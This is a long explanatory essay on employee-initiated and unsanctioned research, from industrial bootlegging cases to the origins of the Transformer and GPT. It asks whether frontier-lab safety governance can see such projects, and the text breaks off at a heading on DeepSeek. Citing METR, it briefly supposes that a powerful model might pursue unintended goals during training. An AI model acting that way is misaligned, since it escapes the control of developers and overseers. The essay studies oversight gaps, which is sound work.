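# Bottom-up employee research in AI companies and how far safety governance can see it

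## What is bottom-up research, and when could anyone notice it?

Bottom-up research is research that employees begin on their own initiative, before any manager has planned or approved it. Management scholars have written about it since the 1960s, in industries from chemicals to software. It also happens at frontier labs, the companies that train some of the world's most capable AI models. There it matters for safety as well as management, because a change in method that one or two people work out on their own can alter what a model can do. Governments and the labs have written rules to control dangerous models, but they can't apply those rules to a project that nobody in charge knows about.

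### Who started it, and who approved it

People who talk about "side projects" tend to confuse where a project came from with its standing with management. Suppose a researcher at a frontier lab suspects that a model would get better at mathematics if its training rewarded it for catching its own mistakes. If she looks into this without being asked, the work is a *bottom-up project*, and it remains one whatever her managers later think of it.

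Her lab might let all its researchers use one day a week, and a small allotment of chips, to work on their own ideas. Anything she works on under that arrangement is a *permitted project*. The best-known schemes are 3M's 15 per cent rule and Google's practice of letting staff spend 20 per cent of their time on personal projects. Criscuolo, Salter and Ter Wal (2014) remark in *Going Underground*, a study of research staff, that few organisations are willing or able to copy them. Management has approved the time but not the idea, and may never learn what she worked on.

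Without such a scheme, she might run her tests overnight on chips that her team has left idle. Her team lead knows and tells her it is fine as long as she does her assigned work, but writes nothing down. This is a *tolerated project*, one that a manager knows of but has not formally approved. According to MIT Sloan Management Review's *Mining Underground Innovation*, many research managers regard such work as harmless and possibly useful, and do not object if people meet their formal duties.

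An *unsanctioned project* is one that no one with authority knows about, or one that continues after a refusal. In the invented lab, the researcher might label her runs as debugging for an approved project so that her lead never hears of the idea, or she might still be working on it in May after her lead turned it down in March.

Management researchers call this bootlegging, though their definitions are a little wider. *Path dependency in unplanned R&D* (Augsdörfer, 2004) describes secretly organised work that lacks official authorisation, appears in no department's plan and has no formal resources, but aims to benefit the company. Criscuolo and her co-authors define it in much the same way, and add that colleagues and sometimes line managers may know while senior management does not. A count of bootleggers will therefore usually include some people whose projects are merely tolerated. *The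 nature of underground innovation* (de Jong, Mulhuijzen and Schemmann, 2025) uses consent as the criterion, covering innovations that employees develop without a manager's consent but with the aim of benefiting the company. A survey question about consent cannot distinguish managers who knew about a project and let it continue from those who never knew. This difference matters a lot for safety, because a manager who knows about a project can still tell the employee to stop.

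A *skunkworks* is a small unit that top management has approved and freed from normal procedures, though people often use the word loosely for all of the above. In the invented lab, the chief scientist decides that self-correction matters, picks seven people, gives them their own chips and excuses them from the quarterly planning round. Augsdörfer calls "skunk work" a false synonym for bootlegging because it has management's approval. The name comes from a secluded department that the aircraft maker Lockheed set up in 1943, whose work was well known to its superiors. According to TechTarget, the department's rules kept reports to a minimum but required a thorough record of important work and a monthly review of costs, including projected costs to the end of the programme.

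A project's standing can change over time, which makes the labels harder to apply than the definitions suggest. Augsdörfer, who drew on 123 interviews at 57 companies in England, France and Germany, found that nearly all bottom-up innovations begin without management's explicit consent but often with its tacit consent. At first they look almost the same as ordinary projects. They become recognisable as bootlegging only as the work continues under cover. A senior technologist quoted by Criscuolo and her co-authors described the usual path: make a small amount of the material, show that it works, bring in a few close colleagues, try a prototype on consumers, and tell the organisation once the results look reasonable.

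### How a method becomes a capability

Describing an AI lab's version of that path takes some vocabulary. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) explains the basics for policymakers. Today's general-purpose models are neural networks, which pass data through layers of simple processing units joined by connections of varying strength. The numbers that record those strengths are the model's *weights*. Training means adjusting the weights repeatedly, using examples, and a *training run* is one such process from start to finish. The result is, in effect, a very large file. Anyone with the file and enough chips can run the model or train it further.

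Developers train AI models in two phases. In pre-training, the model processes billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound, over weeks or months, on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Post-training then refines the model with much less computing. An important post-training technique, *reinforcement learning*, rewards the model for outputs the developer wants and penalises it for others. In mathematics and programming, an automatic check of the answer can supply the reward, so no person needs to grade each attempt. The imaginary researcher's idea belongs to post-training.

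*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) distinguishes two easily confused meanings of *compute*, which is short for computing power. The first is the total number of operations a piece of work uses, measured in *FLOP*, or floating-point operations, which are single steps of arithmetic such as an addition or a multiplication. The second is the speed of the available hardware, measured in FLOP per second. A project can be high on one measure and low on the other. For example, testing a better way to split work across thousands of chips takes a great deal of hardware, but perhaps only for a few minutes, so the total number of operations is tiny.

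Barnett estimates that all the experiments in the paper that introduced the Transformer, the 2017 design behind most current models, used about 4×10^19 FLOP. According to the research institute Epoch AI, the largest known training run, for the model Grok 4, used roughly 5×10^26 FLOP, more than ten million times as much. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, can perform about 10^15 operations a second at its peak, and training jobs typically reach between a seventh and a third of that. At those speeds, one H100 would take one to three days to run the Transformer experiments. Even at peak speed, it would take about 16,000 years to train Grok 4.

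An *algorithmic innovation* is a change in method that gives more capability for the same compute or makes larger training runs possible. It passes through roughly five stages.

Bottom-up research starts as an *idea*, which requires no chips, just some reading, a page of notes, or a conversation over lunch. The researcher then runs a *small experiment*, in which she trains a small model, or trains an existing one a little further, on a few chips for some hours or days. She does this once with the new method and once without, and compares the results. An unknown number of these experiments fail and, as Barnett points out, never reach a published paper.

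A good result in a small model may vanish in a large one, so the next stage is a *large-scale test*. Barnett notes that this often takes much more compute than the original research did. Epoch AI reports that engineers often call the experimental runs that prepare for a big model "derisking runs". Some methods, called *scale-dependent innovations*, help more as training compute grows, so a small experiment will understate them. Large numbers of chips are scarce, so by this stage the researcher will probably have to ask somebody for them. The stage ends when the lab adopts the method in the final training run of a new model.

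In *internal deployment*, the lab's own staff and systems use the model, often before any public release. Bengio and colleagues observe that outsiders know little about how most advanced models are made and tested, especially those in internal use. *Public release* comes last, when customers gain access to the model or anyone can download its weights.

Most of AI labs' spending on research compute goes to work that the public never hears about. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that the final training runs of released models took about 10 per cent of OpenAI's research compute spending in 2024. Over slightly later periods, the shares were about 12 per cent at Z.ai and about 23 per cent at MiniMax, both Chinese companies. The rest paid for experiments at various scales, generating training data, and models that were never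 released. These figures measure spending rather than computing operations, and they cover only three companies. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* mentions the same pattern at other labs. A small unplanned experiment would therefore run alongside a great deal of legitimate experimentation.

"Large-scale" has no fixed meaning either. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, calculates that a single Microsoft site in Atlanta could carry out 23 training runs a month of the size that produced GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023. The original run took 90 to 100 days. A run of that size was once the largest in the industry and is now small enough to be an experiment.

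The stages also overlap, and a project can skip one. A small experiment uses little compute, but the model in it can be strong. A post-training researcher can start from weights that cost her employer hundreds of millions of dollars and change the model's behaviour for very little more. Bengio and colleagues cite one case in which a developer reportedly spent about $10,000 to fine-tune a model on the reasoning of a stronger one. Such work could go from an experiment on a few chips to daily use by colleagues without any large test in between.

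### What it takes to see a project

Governance here means the people who can halt a project on safety grounds, such as a team lead, a lab's safety committee or a regulator, and the rules they apply. Governance "sees" a project when someone with the power to stop it knows that it exists and what it could do, in time to act.

The team lead who lets the researcher use idle chips knows that her project exists and could easily end it, but neither of them knows what her method would do in a model a thousand times larger. Some of this ignorance is unavoidable, even for a manager who has read every line of the project's code. Bengio and colleagues describe capabilities that arise unexpectedly in training and are hard to predict even with full information about the set-up. They also warn that results on tests before deployment do not reliably predict how a model will perform in real use.

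A lab's safety team can also understand the danger and miss the project. The team may have read the literature on self-correcting models and written a careful memo on how such a model might find flaws in other people's software. The memo is of little use if nobody on the team knows that a colleague is training one. The colleague's office-mate may have known about the project for months and understood what it could lead to. He has no power to stop it, so his knowledge helps governance only if he passes it on.

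Time is the hardest condition to pin down, because the deadline depends on the harm. *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025), by the model evaluation organisation METR, contrasts AI with products like cars and toys, which suit testing before sale because the main danger is to the customer. A powerful model can do damage before release if staff misuse it, a thief steals its weights, or it pursues unintended goals during training. METR adds that some of these risks are easier to undo than others. If a lab stops using a model internally, the risks from that use end, but somebody can still steal the weights. A test in the week before release may therefore protect customers but come too late to prevent a theft. METR directed its criticism partly at the labs' own safety frameworks, the published policies that tie specific safeguards to specific levels of dangerous capability.

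How visible a project is also depends on who is looking. The chief scientist who set up the skunkworks meets all three conditions about as well as anyone can, but a regulator may not know the unit exists.

A project is easiest to stop while it is still an idea, but at that stage there is hardly anything to judge. By internal deployment the lab can test a real model, but the work is harder to stop because the weights exist and several people know the method. Bootlegging makes this problem worse almost by design. In *Do formal management practices impact the emergence of bootlegging behavior?*, Globocnik and Salomo describe bootleggers as gathering their own resources until the idea is clear enough for an informed decision. Criscuolo, Salter and Ter Wal count the delay as a benefit, because firms tend to reject unfamiliar ideas that they judge too early. They have a point, since a lab that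 judged every idea on the day it appeared would probably lose good ones, including ideas that make models safer. But a project hidden from sceptical managers for months is also hidden from safety reviewers.

How much this matters depends on two questions of fact. The first is how much of the important progress in AI began as bottom-up work, and how much of that work was unsanctioned rather than merely informal. The second is which form of oversight would first alert someone able to stop such a project: a legal threshold on training compute, a lab's safety commitments, or its internal review. The answers interact. If nearly every valuable method needs a large-scale test before it is worth much, whoever allocates the chips will learn of it at that point, however quietly it began. But methods that go straight from a few chips into daily use inside the lab would get past that check.

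## What does the history of industrial research show about unsanctioned projects?

Employees in older industries worked on ideas their managers had not approved long before AI labs existed. Most people know this history through a few stories in which a stubborn engineer defies the boss and turns out to be right. These stories are mostly true in outline, but in the two best-documented ones, managers close to the project knew about it almost from the start. Surveys and interviews with research staff suggest that the typical hidden project is a modest improvement to something the company already makes.

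### The famous cases

Lockheed's Skunk Works had top management's backing, so it was not an unsanctioned project, though it often appears alongside these stories. According to Augsdörfer, the engineer Kelly Johnson founded it and led it for 32 years, and its aircraft included the U-2 and SR-71 spy planes and the F-117 stealth fighter.

The best-known rebel is Chuck House, an engineer at Hewlett-Packard (HP). In the popular version of his story, told in the IT History Society's *Charles (Chuck) H. House*, he wanted to build a large-screen display in the 1960s, and HP's co-founder David Packard told him the idea was stupid. House built it anyway, customers loved it, and Packard gave him a "Medal of Defiance".

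*The Inside Story of the HP 1300A X-Y Display* (House, 2011) gives a different account, in which the project began as an assignment. In 1966 House's boss showed him a list of eighteen possible projects, and he chose a monitor for airport control towers that the US aviation regulator had requested. A colleague had a new lens that could shorten the picture tube from 54 inches to 18, but it blurred the letters that identified each aircraft, so the prototype was no use to the regulator. House loved the pictures it could show and went looking for other uses without being asked. From then on, the project was effectively bottom-up.

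HP did not let engineers visit customers alone or show them prototypes. House went over his boss's head to the next manager up, Dar Howard, who let him take the machine on a family trip to California at Christmas. House met twenty potential customers in two weeks. Packard was unimpressed at the division's review in February, and told the executives that when he came back the next year, "I don't want to see this project in the lab." The marketing manager's first forecast was 31 sales. Howard still let the team continue, which House estimates cost about $60,000 extra over nine months. HP's workshops worked overtime for House in exchange for a case of beer and a keg. The display was already in production when Packard returned and lost his temper, and House pointed out that it was no longer in the lab.

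The project was unsanctioned, since the team carried on after Packard refused it. But House's managers always knew about it, and one of them authorised the money. HP eventually sold 17,000 of the large displays, for $35 million. Howard removed House from running the programme after House gave a tactless speech about how companies treat innovators. House reckons the aftermath set his career back five years.

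The Sidewinder, a heat-seeking missile that the US Navy has used since 1956, began with even more local support. William McLean, a physicist, ran the aviation ordnance division at the Naval Ordnance Test Station, a Navy laboratory at China Lake, California. A member of the design team co-wrote the fullest account, *Sidewinder* (Invention & Technology, 1989). According to that account, the Navy and the Air Force both insisted on radar-guided missiles because radar works through cloud. According to *Freedom's Flying Snake*, the Navy's Bureau of Aeronautics wanted a large missile that could hit a bomber from as far away as possible. McLean expected such weapons to be bulky, expensive and unreliable. He thought an infrared sensor the size of a dime would be good enough, since hardly any military missions went through cloud.

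McLean started designing a guidance system in 1947 and proposed a "heat-homing rocket" to the station's management in 1949. His superiors at China Lake knew about the work, but Washington was an obstacle. Guided missiles lay outside the station's original charter, according to the China Lake Museum, and the Bureau of Aeronautics wanted control of all of them. For two years McLean relied on the station's discretionary money and on Navy funds meant for fuzes, the devices that set off a warhead. The team called the work "Local Fuze Project 602", on the theory that a seeker was a fuze that moved closer to the target before going off. Scientists and technicians from around the station volunteered their help.

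As the work grew more expensive, officials from Washington came to look. The team won them over with demonstrations, including a radar antenna that turned to follow a person holding a lit cigarette. In 1951 Admiral William Parsons, deputy chief of the Navy's Bureau of Ordnance, approved the missile, and the station soon received the first instalment of $3 million. In September 1953, after more than a dozen failed shots, a missile finally passed within six inches of a target drone. By then, more than 200 people at the station were working on the project.

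The Office of Naval Research's *Sidewinder missile* calls the weapon a former "side project", a fair description since nobody seems to have ordered McLean to stop. His project was tolerated at China Lake but disguised from the people who controlled missile policy, so whether it counts as hidden depends on the level of the Navy.

Tetsuya Mizoguchi developed Toshiba's laptop in secret after management rejected the idea, according to MIT Sloan Management Review, which relies on a 1997 case study by the management scholar P. A. Abetti. He had seen a demand for light, portable computers when personal computers were all large desktop machines, and the laptop came out in 1985. But Mizoguchi was an executive in the mainframe division, and an executive can usually draw on people and money that a junior researcher cannot.

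3M's Post-it note is a weaker example of an unsanctioned project. *Don't cramp my style!* (Criscuolo and ter Wal, 2017) traces it to 1968, when an employee came up with the wrong type of glue and the company dropped the project. The inventor kept working on it "underground" for six years until a colleague helped come up with the idea of sticky notes. The work was bottom-up, but it is harder to call unsanctioned, because 3M's 15 per cent rule may have covered ideas that the company had given up on.

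A much less famous case fits the label better. In autumn 1982 a Dr Cook, a senior researcher at the drug company Beecham, read about a membrane filter for dairy products and fruit juice. Cook thought it might help extract a compound from the broth in which Beecham grew it. Augsdörfer reports that the manager bluntly rejected the idea. The team then worked on it secretly for twelve months, with the knowledge of the filter's supplier. Beecham eventually invested tens of millions of pounds in a new plant that used the technology. A better production process is a typical result of a hidden project, although the size of this investment was unusual.

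Cook's team could test a filter in secret but could hardly have built the plant that way. House needed HP's production line, and McLean needed aircraft and rocket ranges. In each case the employees hid the cheap work but had to persuade someone before the expensive work could start.

### How common hidden projects are

For a long time, most of the evidence was stories like these. Augsdörfer found 41 publications that discussed bootlegging, most of which offered a single case or a few lines. One author based his argument mainly on a case that seems to have been untrue.

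Augsdörfer's own research, published as a journal article in 2005, covered companies in eight fields, from software to health care. In each company he tried to question both the head of research and a bootlegger. He found bootlegging in every industry. On average, 5 to 10 per cent of a laboratory's researchers did it, and it took up about 5 to 10 per cent of their working hours. That amounts to between 0.25 and 1 per cent of all research labour. One manager called it "peanuts" next to the R&D budget. People tended to exaggerate their hidden work, so Augsdörfer suspected that the true share of bootleggers was smaller. However, he chose the companies arbitrarily and warned that his tables had no real statistical value.

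De Jong and his colleagues found a much higher figure at Ford. Utrecht University's *Underground innovation* describes interviews with 39 research and development staff in Germany and a survey sent to 929 in Germany and the UK. Between 2018 and 2021, 45 per cent had projects under way that management had not formally commissioned. That figure includes anyone who had even one such project in about four years, so it may include people whom Augsdörfer would not have counted as bootleggers.

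It also covers a lot of work that supervisors knew about. Max Mulhuijzen, one of the researchers, told Utrecht University that most employees with projects relevant to their field worked on them in spare hours during the working day, and that how much their supervisors knew was a grey area. Some employees took more trouble to hide their projects. One pretended to be extremely busy, and others entered wild ideas in an innovation contest to win a few hours a week, which they then spent on something else.

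Criscuolo, Salter and Ter Wal studied one large multinational, which they call Neptune, in *Going Underground*. The company gave its scientists no time for their own ideas and made them account for their hours in work plans that managers audited. The researchers interviewed 25 senior technical staff and ten R&D managers. People were reluctant to describe hidden work in a study that the company supported, so the researchers followed up in 2010 with an anonymous survey of all 600 senior scientists and engineers. Of the 408 who replied, 238 gave answers complete enough to analyse. On average, they recalled spending 14 per cent of their working time on unofficial side projects three years earlier.

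That is a lot for a company that audited people's time. But Criscuolo and her co-authors used mild phrases such as "unofficial projects" because they feared that stronger ones would put people off. Some of the 14 per cent must therefore have been tinkering that a line manager would have approved.

Neither the Ford nor the Neptune figure shows how much of the work was hidden from every manager. The best evidence on this comes from Masoudnia's (2012) doctoral thesis. He interviewed 55 people who had run hidden projects and discussed one project in detail with each. He found them through his own contacts and at engineering conferences to avoid going through their employers.

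Of the 55 projects, 49 eventually reached the people who could approve them. In 42 of those cases, the employee first told their direct manager, often in a casual chat, and kept the work hidden from everyone higher up. Eight told their manager because they wanted resources, 13 because they did not want the manager to feel bypassed, and 22 because they wanted support when they later asked for approval. Some managers helped keep the project secret. One knew his superiors would never approve spending two and a half months on an idea, but he thought it was worth doing and did not tell them. In most of the other cases, the direct manager could approve the project alone, but three employees distrusted their managers and went around them.

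In the interviews reported in *The Presence of Bootlegging Activity in the R&D Department of High-Technology Firms* (Szwejczewski and Masoudnia, 2022), even among people who hid their work, complete secrecy usually ended before formal approval. The interviews cannot show how widespread hidden work is, because the paper describes everyone interviewed as a serial bootlegger.

### What hidden projects produce

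Augsdörfer found that bootlegging rarely leads to radical inventions, although several management writers had assumed it does because an employee would have no need to hide an ordinary idea. At one engineering company, which he gives as a rough guide, 40 per cent of bootlegging consisted of small tests to check whether an idea was worth proposing for next year's plan, and 34 per cent went on improving existing products or processes. Another 20 per cent was troubleshooting, in which people did urgent favours for colleagues, often to cover up somebody's mistake. Only 5 per cent went on new products or processes, and 1 per cent on pure science.

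His explanation is that modern products are too complicated for one person to develop in a few spare hours. Even a paint spray-gun takes expertise in electronics, mechanics, fluid mechanics and pneumatics. Teams sometimes bootlegged together to get round this, but improving one part of an existing product was much easier.

Masoudnia checked the same point more formally. Of his 55 projects, 39 led to an innovation. He used a standard scheme to sort these by whether the core concept changed and whether the way the parts fit together changed. Both changed in only three, which he classed as radical. Only one of the two changed in 21, and neither changed in the other 15. None of the 39 created a product that was new to the market, but 20 were significant improvements, and 20 contained an invention that the company either applied to patent or valued enough to keep secret.

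Hidden work also seems to help the people who do it, at least in the right surroundings. Neptune's managers rated each scientist every year on contributions to new products, processes and the like, and 24 per cent of the sample in *Going Underground* had the top rating. A scientist who had spent 23 per cent of their time on hidden projects three years earlier, instead of the average 14 per cent, was 17 per cent more likely to get it. *Going Underground* also found that earlier ratings did not predict later hidden work, which suggests that the link does not arise simply because successful people get more freedom to tinker.

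The benefit depended heavily on where people worked. Extra bootlegging made no difference to the rating in units with a poor record of innovation or where few colleagues bootlegged. Criscuolo and her co-authors regard hidden work in such places as a costly use of company resources. They studied a single firm and relied on people's memories of how they had spent their time. The rating also covered everything a scientist did in the year, so hidden work may have helped mainly by improving official projects.

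*Organizational Antecedents to Bootlegging* (Globocnik, Peña Häufler and Salomo, 2022) compared 124 firms, using 930 respondents. Where employees were more inclined to bootleg, the firm's innovation projects tended to be more novel as a group. Bootlegging was more common where firms encouraged employees' own ideas and less common where senior managers were involved. This result and Augsdörfer's finding that hidden projects are mostly incremental could both be true, because Augsdörfer judged individual projects, and a few unusual projects could make a firm's whole portfolio look more novel even if the rest were small fixes. Firms that favor novelty may also attract people who ignore the rules, in which case bootlegging would not be the cause of the more novel portfolio.

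Motives help explain why so much of the output is ordinary. The Ford researchers distinguish missionaries, who want the company to adopt their idea, from users, who want to fix a problem in their own work, and explorers, who follow their curiosity. The study grew out of an anecdote about a user. According to Utrecht University, a trainee at Ford built an app to run a test procedure over Bluetooth, which cut it from five hours to five minutes. He told no one because he saw it as a fix for his own problem. A supervisor found out only because he wondered why the trainee was using his phone.

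Most of the people Masoudnia heard from would have counted as missionaries. They kept their projects secret because their ideas were too uncertain to get past a manager's first look, and they wanted evidence before asking for approval. He found no sign that they enjoyed breaking rules for its own sake, although Augsdörfer had earlier claimed that the thrill of forbidden work was part of the attraction. Thirty of the 55 said they preferred official projects or a mix of official and unofficial ones.

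Nearly all the researchers conclude that unsanctioned projects suit the company. Utrecht University reports that the Ford projects did not take away from people's assigned duties and often benefited the firm. Augsdörfer's interviews produced 28 statements that most bootlegging met business needs and five that it did not. These findings warrant some caution because much of the evidence comes from bootleggers and from companies proud of them, and a Ford manager worked with the researchers there.

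### The projects nobody hears about

Survivorship bias is the mistake of judging a whole group by the members that lasted long enough to be noticed. Suppose 1,000 engineers start hidden projects. Six hundred quietly give up, 397 make some product a little better, and three invent something famous. A historian who works backwards from famous products will find only the three engineers who succeeded most.

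Failed hidden projects are especially likely to go unrecorded because the employee controls the record, whereas a failed official project leaves a budget line. Six of Masoudnia's 55 projects never reached the decision makers. In one, the employee sensed that management wasn't interested. Another was a backup for an official project that worked. Others had no financial benefit for the company. Six of 55 is probably an underestimate of the usual failure rate, as people may prefer to talk about their successful projects.

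Companies then filter the stories again. Most of the cases firms offered Augsdörfer were about new products, although his interviews showed that bootleggers rarely developed any. Twenty-six of the projects firms told him about had entered official development or were expected to, but he warned that this was partly because the firms had picked successes. When he asked about bootlegging in general, he received seven answers that its technical success rate was lower than that of normal research and only two that it was higher.

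People also leave inconvenient details out of the surviving stories when they retell them. Gifford Pinchot's 1985 book *Intrapreneuring*, which first made House famous, left out the damage to his career. The popular version also omits Howard, the manager who let the project continue. The medal was a gag gift at a leaving party, and House didn't learn for twenty years that Packard had agreed to it. Packard later described the award as honouring insubordination "when the guy is right". HP presumably had other engineers who ignored an order, were wrong and received no medal.

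The famous cases and the surveys therefore don't contradict each other. Most hidden projects are small, and a few matter a great deal. Augsdörfer thinks earlier writers saw so many breakthroughs because they were looking for them. The cases prove that an employee can start something important against a manager's wishes, but they don't show how often this happens. Masoudnia's three radical innovations out of 39 aren't a general rate either, because they come from practised bootleggers whom he found through personal contacts.

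For a company's financial planning, ordinary unsanctioned projects probably matter most, since they cost little and usually help a bit. Safety reviewers have more reason to care about the rare projects with large effects, but there is the least evidence about those.

### What carries over to AI labs

Researchers in AI labs probably behave much like the researchers in this history. They also have half-formed ideas, managers who might say no, and a good reason to wait until they have results. If they behave like Masoudnia's interviewees, a direct manager will often be the first person with any authority to hear about a hidden project, but several of the managers in his study kept such projects from their own superiors. Someone who checked only the name and budget of McLean's fuze project would have missed the Sidewinder, and a researcher in an AI lab could similarly hide a project by labeling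 its training runs as debugging.

How far an unsanctioned project gets before it surfaces seems to depend on what it needs. Of the 49 projects in Masoudnia's study that surfaced, 39 did so either once the employee had shown that the idea could work or after a study of its costs and market. In nine cases the employee needed official backing to continue. Working in secret, drug researchers struggled to finish even tests on cells and could not test on people at all. The two projects that got furthest were both software, and their developers had finished 80 and 90 per cent of the work before they told the decision makers. They were unusual even in information technology, where ten of the fourteen projects that surfaced did so at the two earlier stages. AI research resembles software development when it needs only a few chips, but a test that needs thousands is more like a drug trial because somebody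 else has to agree to it.

These percentages do not apply to frontier AI labs. None of the studies was designed to sample such labs, and the scientists in the Neptune survey had worked there for almost 20 years on average. The amount of hidden work also depends on how much official freedom researchers have. A lab that lets its researchers choose their own experiments could have a great deal of bottom-up research and very little bootlegging, because few of them would need to hide their work.

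The reassurance in this literature does not apply to safety either. Augsdörfer tells managers who worry about losing control that they have nothing to fear, but the dangers he has in mind are wasted money, delays to official projects and work that strays from the company's strategy. Bootlegging is also usually defined as work meant to benefit the company, which excludes sabotage and theft. The researchers measured ratings, newness and usefulness, and did not ask whether a hidden project had put anyone at risk. Troubleshooting that covers up a colleague's error looks harmless in a study of budgets, but a safety team would want to know about the error.

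An incremental change can also have wider effects when the product is an AI model. Cook's filter improved how one company extracted a drug compound. A new way of rewarding a model during training might also count as incremental in Masoudnia's scheme, since it changes one component and leaves the rest of the design alone. But if the lab adopts it, it could change how the model behaves for everyone who uses it.

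## How did the Transformer and other major AI methods begin?

The Transformer, the 2017 design behind most current AI models, began as a bottom-up project at Google. Its eight inventors have told the story many times, and in their account no manager rejected the project. Researchers following their own ideas also contributed a good deal to the first GPT model, a memory-saving method from the Chinese lab DeepSeek and OpenAI's reasoning models, though much of the evidence for these cases comes from one or two participants. For other landmarks, such as GPT-4 and Google's Gemini, leaders made the plan and secured the money before the work began.

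### Eight people at Google

Before 2017, the best translation programs were recurrent neural networks, which read a sentence one word at a time and update a running summary after each word. Each step has to wait for the one before it, so a chip that can do thousands of calculations at once is mostly idle, and the network tends to lose track of words from far back. The Transformer replaces the running summary with a technique called *attention*, which compares every word in a passage with every other word. For each word, the network computes three lists of numbers: a query, a key and a value. It multiplies the word's query by every word's key to get scores, which measure how relevant the other words are. It then turns the scores into weights that add up to one, and uses the weights to average the values. Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, write this as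 softmax(QKᵀ/√d)V, where d is the length of each key and dividing by its square root stops the scores from growing too large. The number of comparisons rises with the square of the passage's length, but they can all run in parallel.

The Transformer grew out of a practical problem with recurrent networks, which were slow to train. Jakob Uszkoreit, an engineer at Google Research, told the investment firm a16z that he and his colleagues had become dissatisfied with these networks about two years before the Transformer paper. As far as he knew, Google's first neural translation system never trained on all the text the company had collected, because the method was too slow. His group was then working on Google Search problems, which had thousands of times more text. On that much data, crude networks that ignored word order beat the recurrent ones. They were also easily 10 to 20 times faster to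 train, and in some cases 100 times.

A network that ignores word order cannot distinguish "every nearby restaurant except the Italian ones" from "every Italian restaurant except the nearby ones." Uszkoreit therefore wanted a design that could account for word order but still process all the words at once. Attention, which researchers in Montreal had introduced for translation in 2014, looked promising. Almost everyone since then had added it to a recurrent network, but Uszkoreit proposed removing the recurrent part.

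He walked around the office drawing the design on whiteboards, but many of his colleagues didn't believe it would work, according to *AI Superstars That Google Lost* (2023), a Bloomberg column reprinted by Advisor Perspectives. Llion Jones, who later joined the project, said the plan "sounded mad". Google's existing methods for processing text worked well, and many researchers saw no reason to replace them.

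Uszkoreit found his first two partners over lunch in a Google canteen. Illia Polosukhin was about to leave the company and was more willing than most to take a risk, and Ashish Vaswani was looking for a big project. After one such lunch, according to NBC Chicago, Polosukhin went back to his desk and built what may have been the first Transformer. The paper's own note on contributions differs slightly, crediting Vaswani and Polosukhin with designing and building the first models together.

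The others joined through friendships and chance conversations. *USC Alumni Paved Path for ChatGPT* (Dawson, 2023) recounts that Niki Parmar had known Vaswani since he gave a guest lecture at the University of Southern California, where she was a student. Noam Shazeer, who first joined Google in 2000, says in the interview *AI Transformed* that he heard colleagues in the hallway proposing to replace recurrent networks with attention. He answered "Heck yeah!", as he had his own complaints about recurrent networks, which spent most of their time fetching numbers from memory instead of calculating.

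Shazeer proposed scaling by √d and running several attention calculations side by side. Parmar built and tested what the paper calls "countless model variants". Jones wrote the first codebase, and Łukasz Kaiser and Aidan Gomez, who was visiting from the University of Toronto, spent long days replacing it with a faster one. Uszkoreit told a16z that the work needed experts in several unrelated techniques and that there was no single spark. He doubted that any one person could have mastered all the techniques.

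Early experiments gave the team reasons to continue. Jones remembers testing the model on the sentence "The animal didn't cross the street because it was too tired". The model correctly linked "it" to the animal, and to the street when "tired" was replaced with "wide". Uszkoreit, who speaks fluent German, could see that its translations were better than Google Translate's. Jones said at an NVIDIA conference in 2024 that the team had started removing parts of the model to see how much worse it would get, and was surprised when it got better. The remaining parts were mostly attention, which gave the paper its title. The largest version trained for three and a half days on eight chips and beat the best earlier English-to-German systems by a clear margin.

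### What Google's managers knew

No published account says which managers knew about the project in its first weeks. Jones came closest at a conference in October 2025. VentureBeat's *Sakana AI's CTO says he's absolutely sick of transformers* reports that he called the project "very organic, bottom up" and said management did not pressure anyone to work on a particular topic or publish a set number of papers. By his account, managers did not interfere, but they may still have known all about the project. Uszkoreit had also been drawing the design on whiteboards around the office, which suggests the work was not secret.

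Former Google staff told the Bloomberg columnist that ideas at the time needed approval from several layers of management. The examples are about products, so this may not contradict Jones. Polosukhin complained that Google would not move on anything smaller than a billion-dollar business, but praised its research division as an "amazing environment". A team could probably try a new translation model without much permission, but it would have needed approval to put a chatbot on Google's home page.

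By 23 May 2017, at least Google's patent staff knew about the Transformer and thought it worth protecting. Google's patent on the design names all eight authors and claims priority from an application filed that day. The filing came a few days after the submission deadline for the conference where they presented the paper, and about three weeks before they posted it online.

The company then let the authors publish everything. In *Transformer*, an August post on Google's research blog, Uszkoreit (2017) explained the design as a better way for computers to understand language. Google began using Transformers in its translation service in 2018, according to Polosukhin. It also used them to build the chatbots Meena and LaMDA, but did not release a chatbot to the general public until 2023, after OpenAI's ChatGPT became a success.

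The Transformer departed from the usual order of the five stages because it became public after experiments on a few chips, before any company had tested it at a large scale. An outside lab was among the first to find out what it could do with more data and computing. A safety reviewer at Google could have read the whole paper in May 2017 and seen only a very good translation system.

The Transformer's creators expected it to be useful for more than translation. Vaswani told Dawson that he was looking for a single model that could handle text, images and other kinds of data together, and Gomez has said that this aim was there from "day zero". But hoping that a method will be general is much weaker than predicting ChatGPT, and the Bloomberg column says the creators did not realise how much they had found.

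### The first GPT model

The first GPT model came from Alec Radford's research at OpenAI, then a small non-profit lab. In April 2017 he, Rafal Jozefowicz and Ilya Sutskever published an experiment with a recurrent network. They trained it for a month on four chips to predict the next character in 82 million Amazon reviews. They had not taught it anything about opinions, but a single unit in the network tracked whether a review was favourable. This suggested that a model could learn something about meaning just by predicting text.

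The Transformer paper appeared two months later. Sutskever recalled in a 2023 conversation with Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, that within a day he and his colleagues saw that the new design solved their trouble with long passages. They switched to it straight away. Radford, Sutskever and two colleagues then trained a Transformer to predict the next word in about 7,000 unpublished books, and afterwards adjusted it for particular tasks such as answering questions. In June 2018 they reported that it beat the best previous results on nine of twelve tests.

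The project was small even for its own lab. The main training run took a month on eight chips. In the same month, OpenAI announced a system that played the video game Dota 2 and had trained on 256 chips and 128,000 processor cores. The company's leaders had evidently not yet decided to give language models most of its computing power.

They could see Radford's project, though. Sutskever, a co-founder who directed OpenAI's research, was an author of both papers. He has said the lab was interested from its earliest days in what a model could learn by predicting the next piece of data. It is therefore hard to say how much of the idea was Radford's own and how much came from Sutskever. OpenAI put more resources into the approach after the 2018 result, and in 2019 it announced GPT-2, which was more than ten times larger than the 2018 model.

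### DeepSeek's multi-head latent attention

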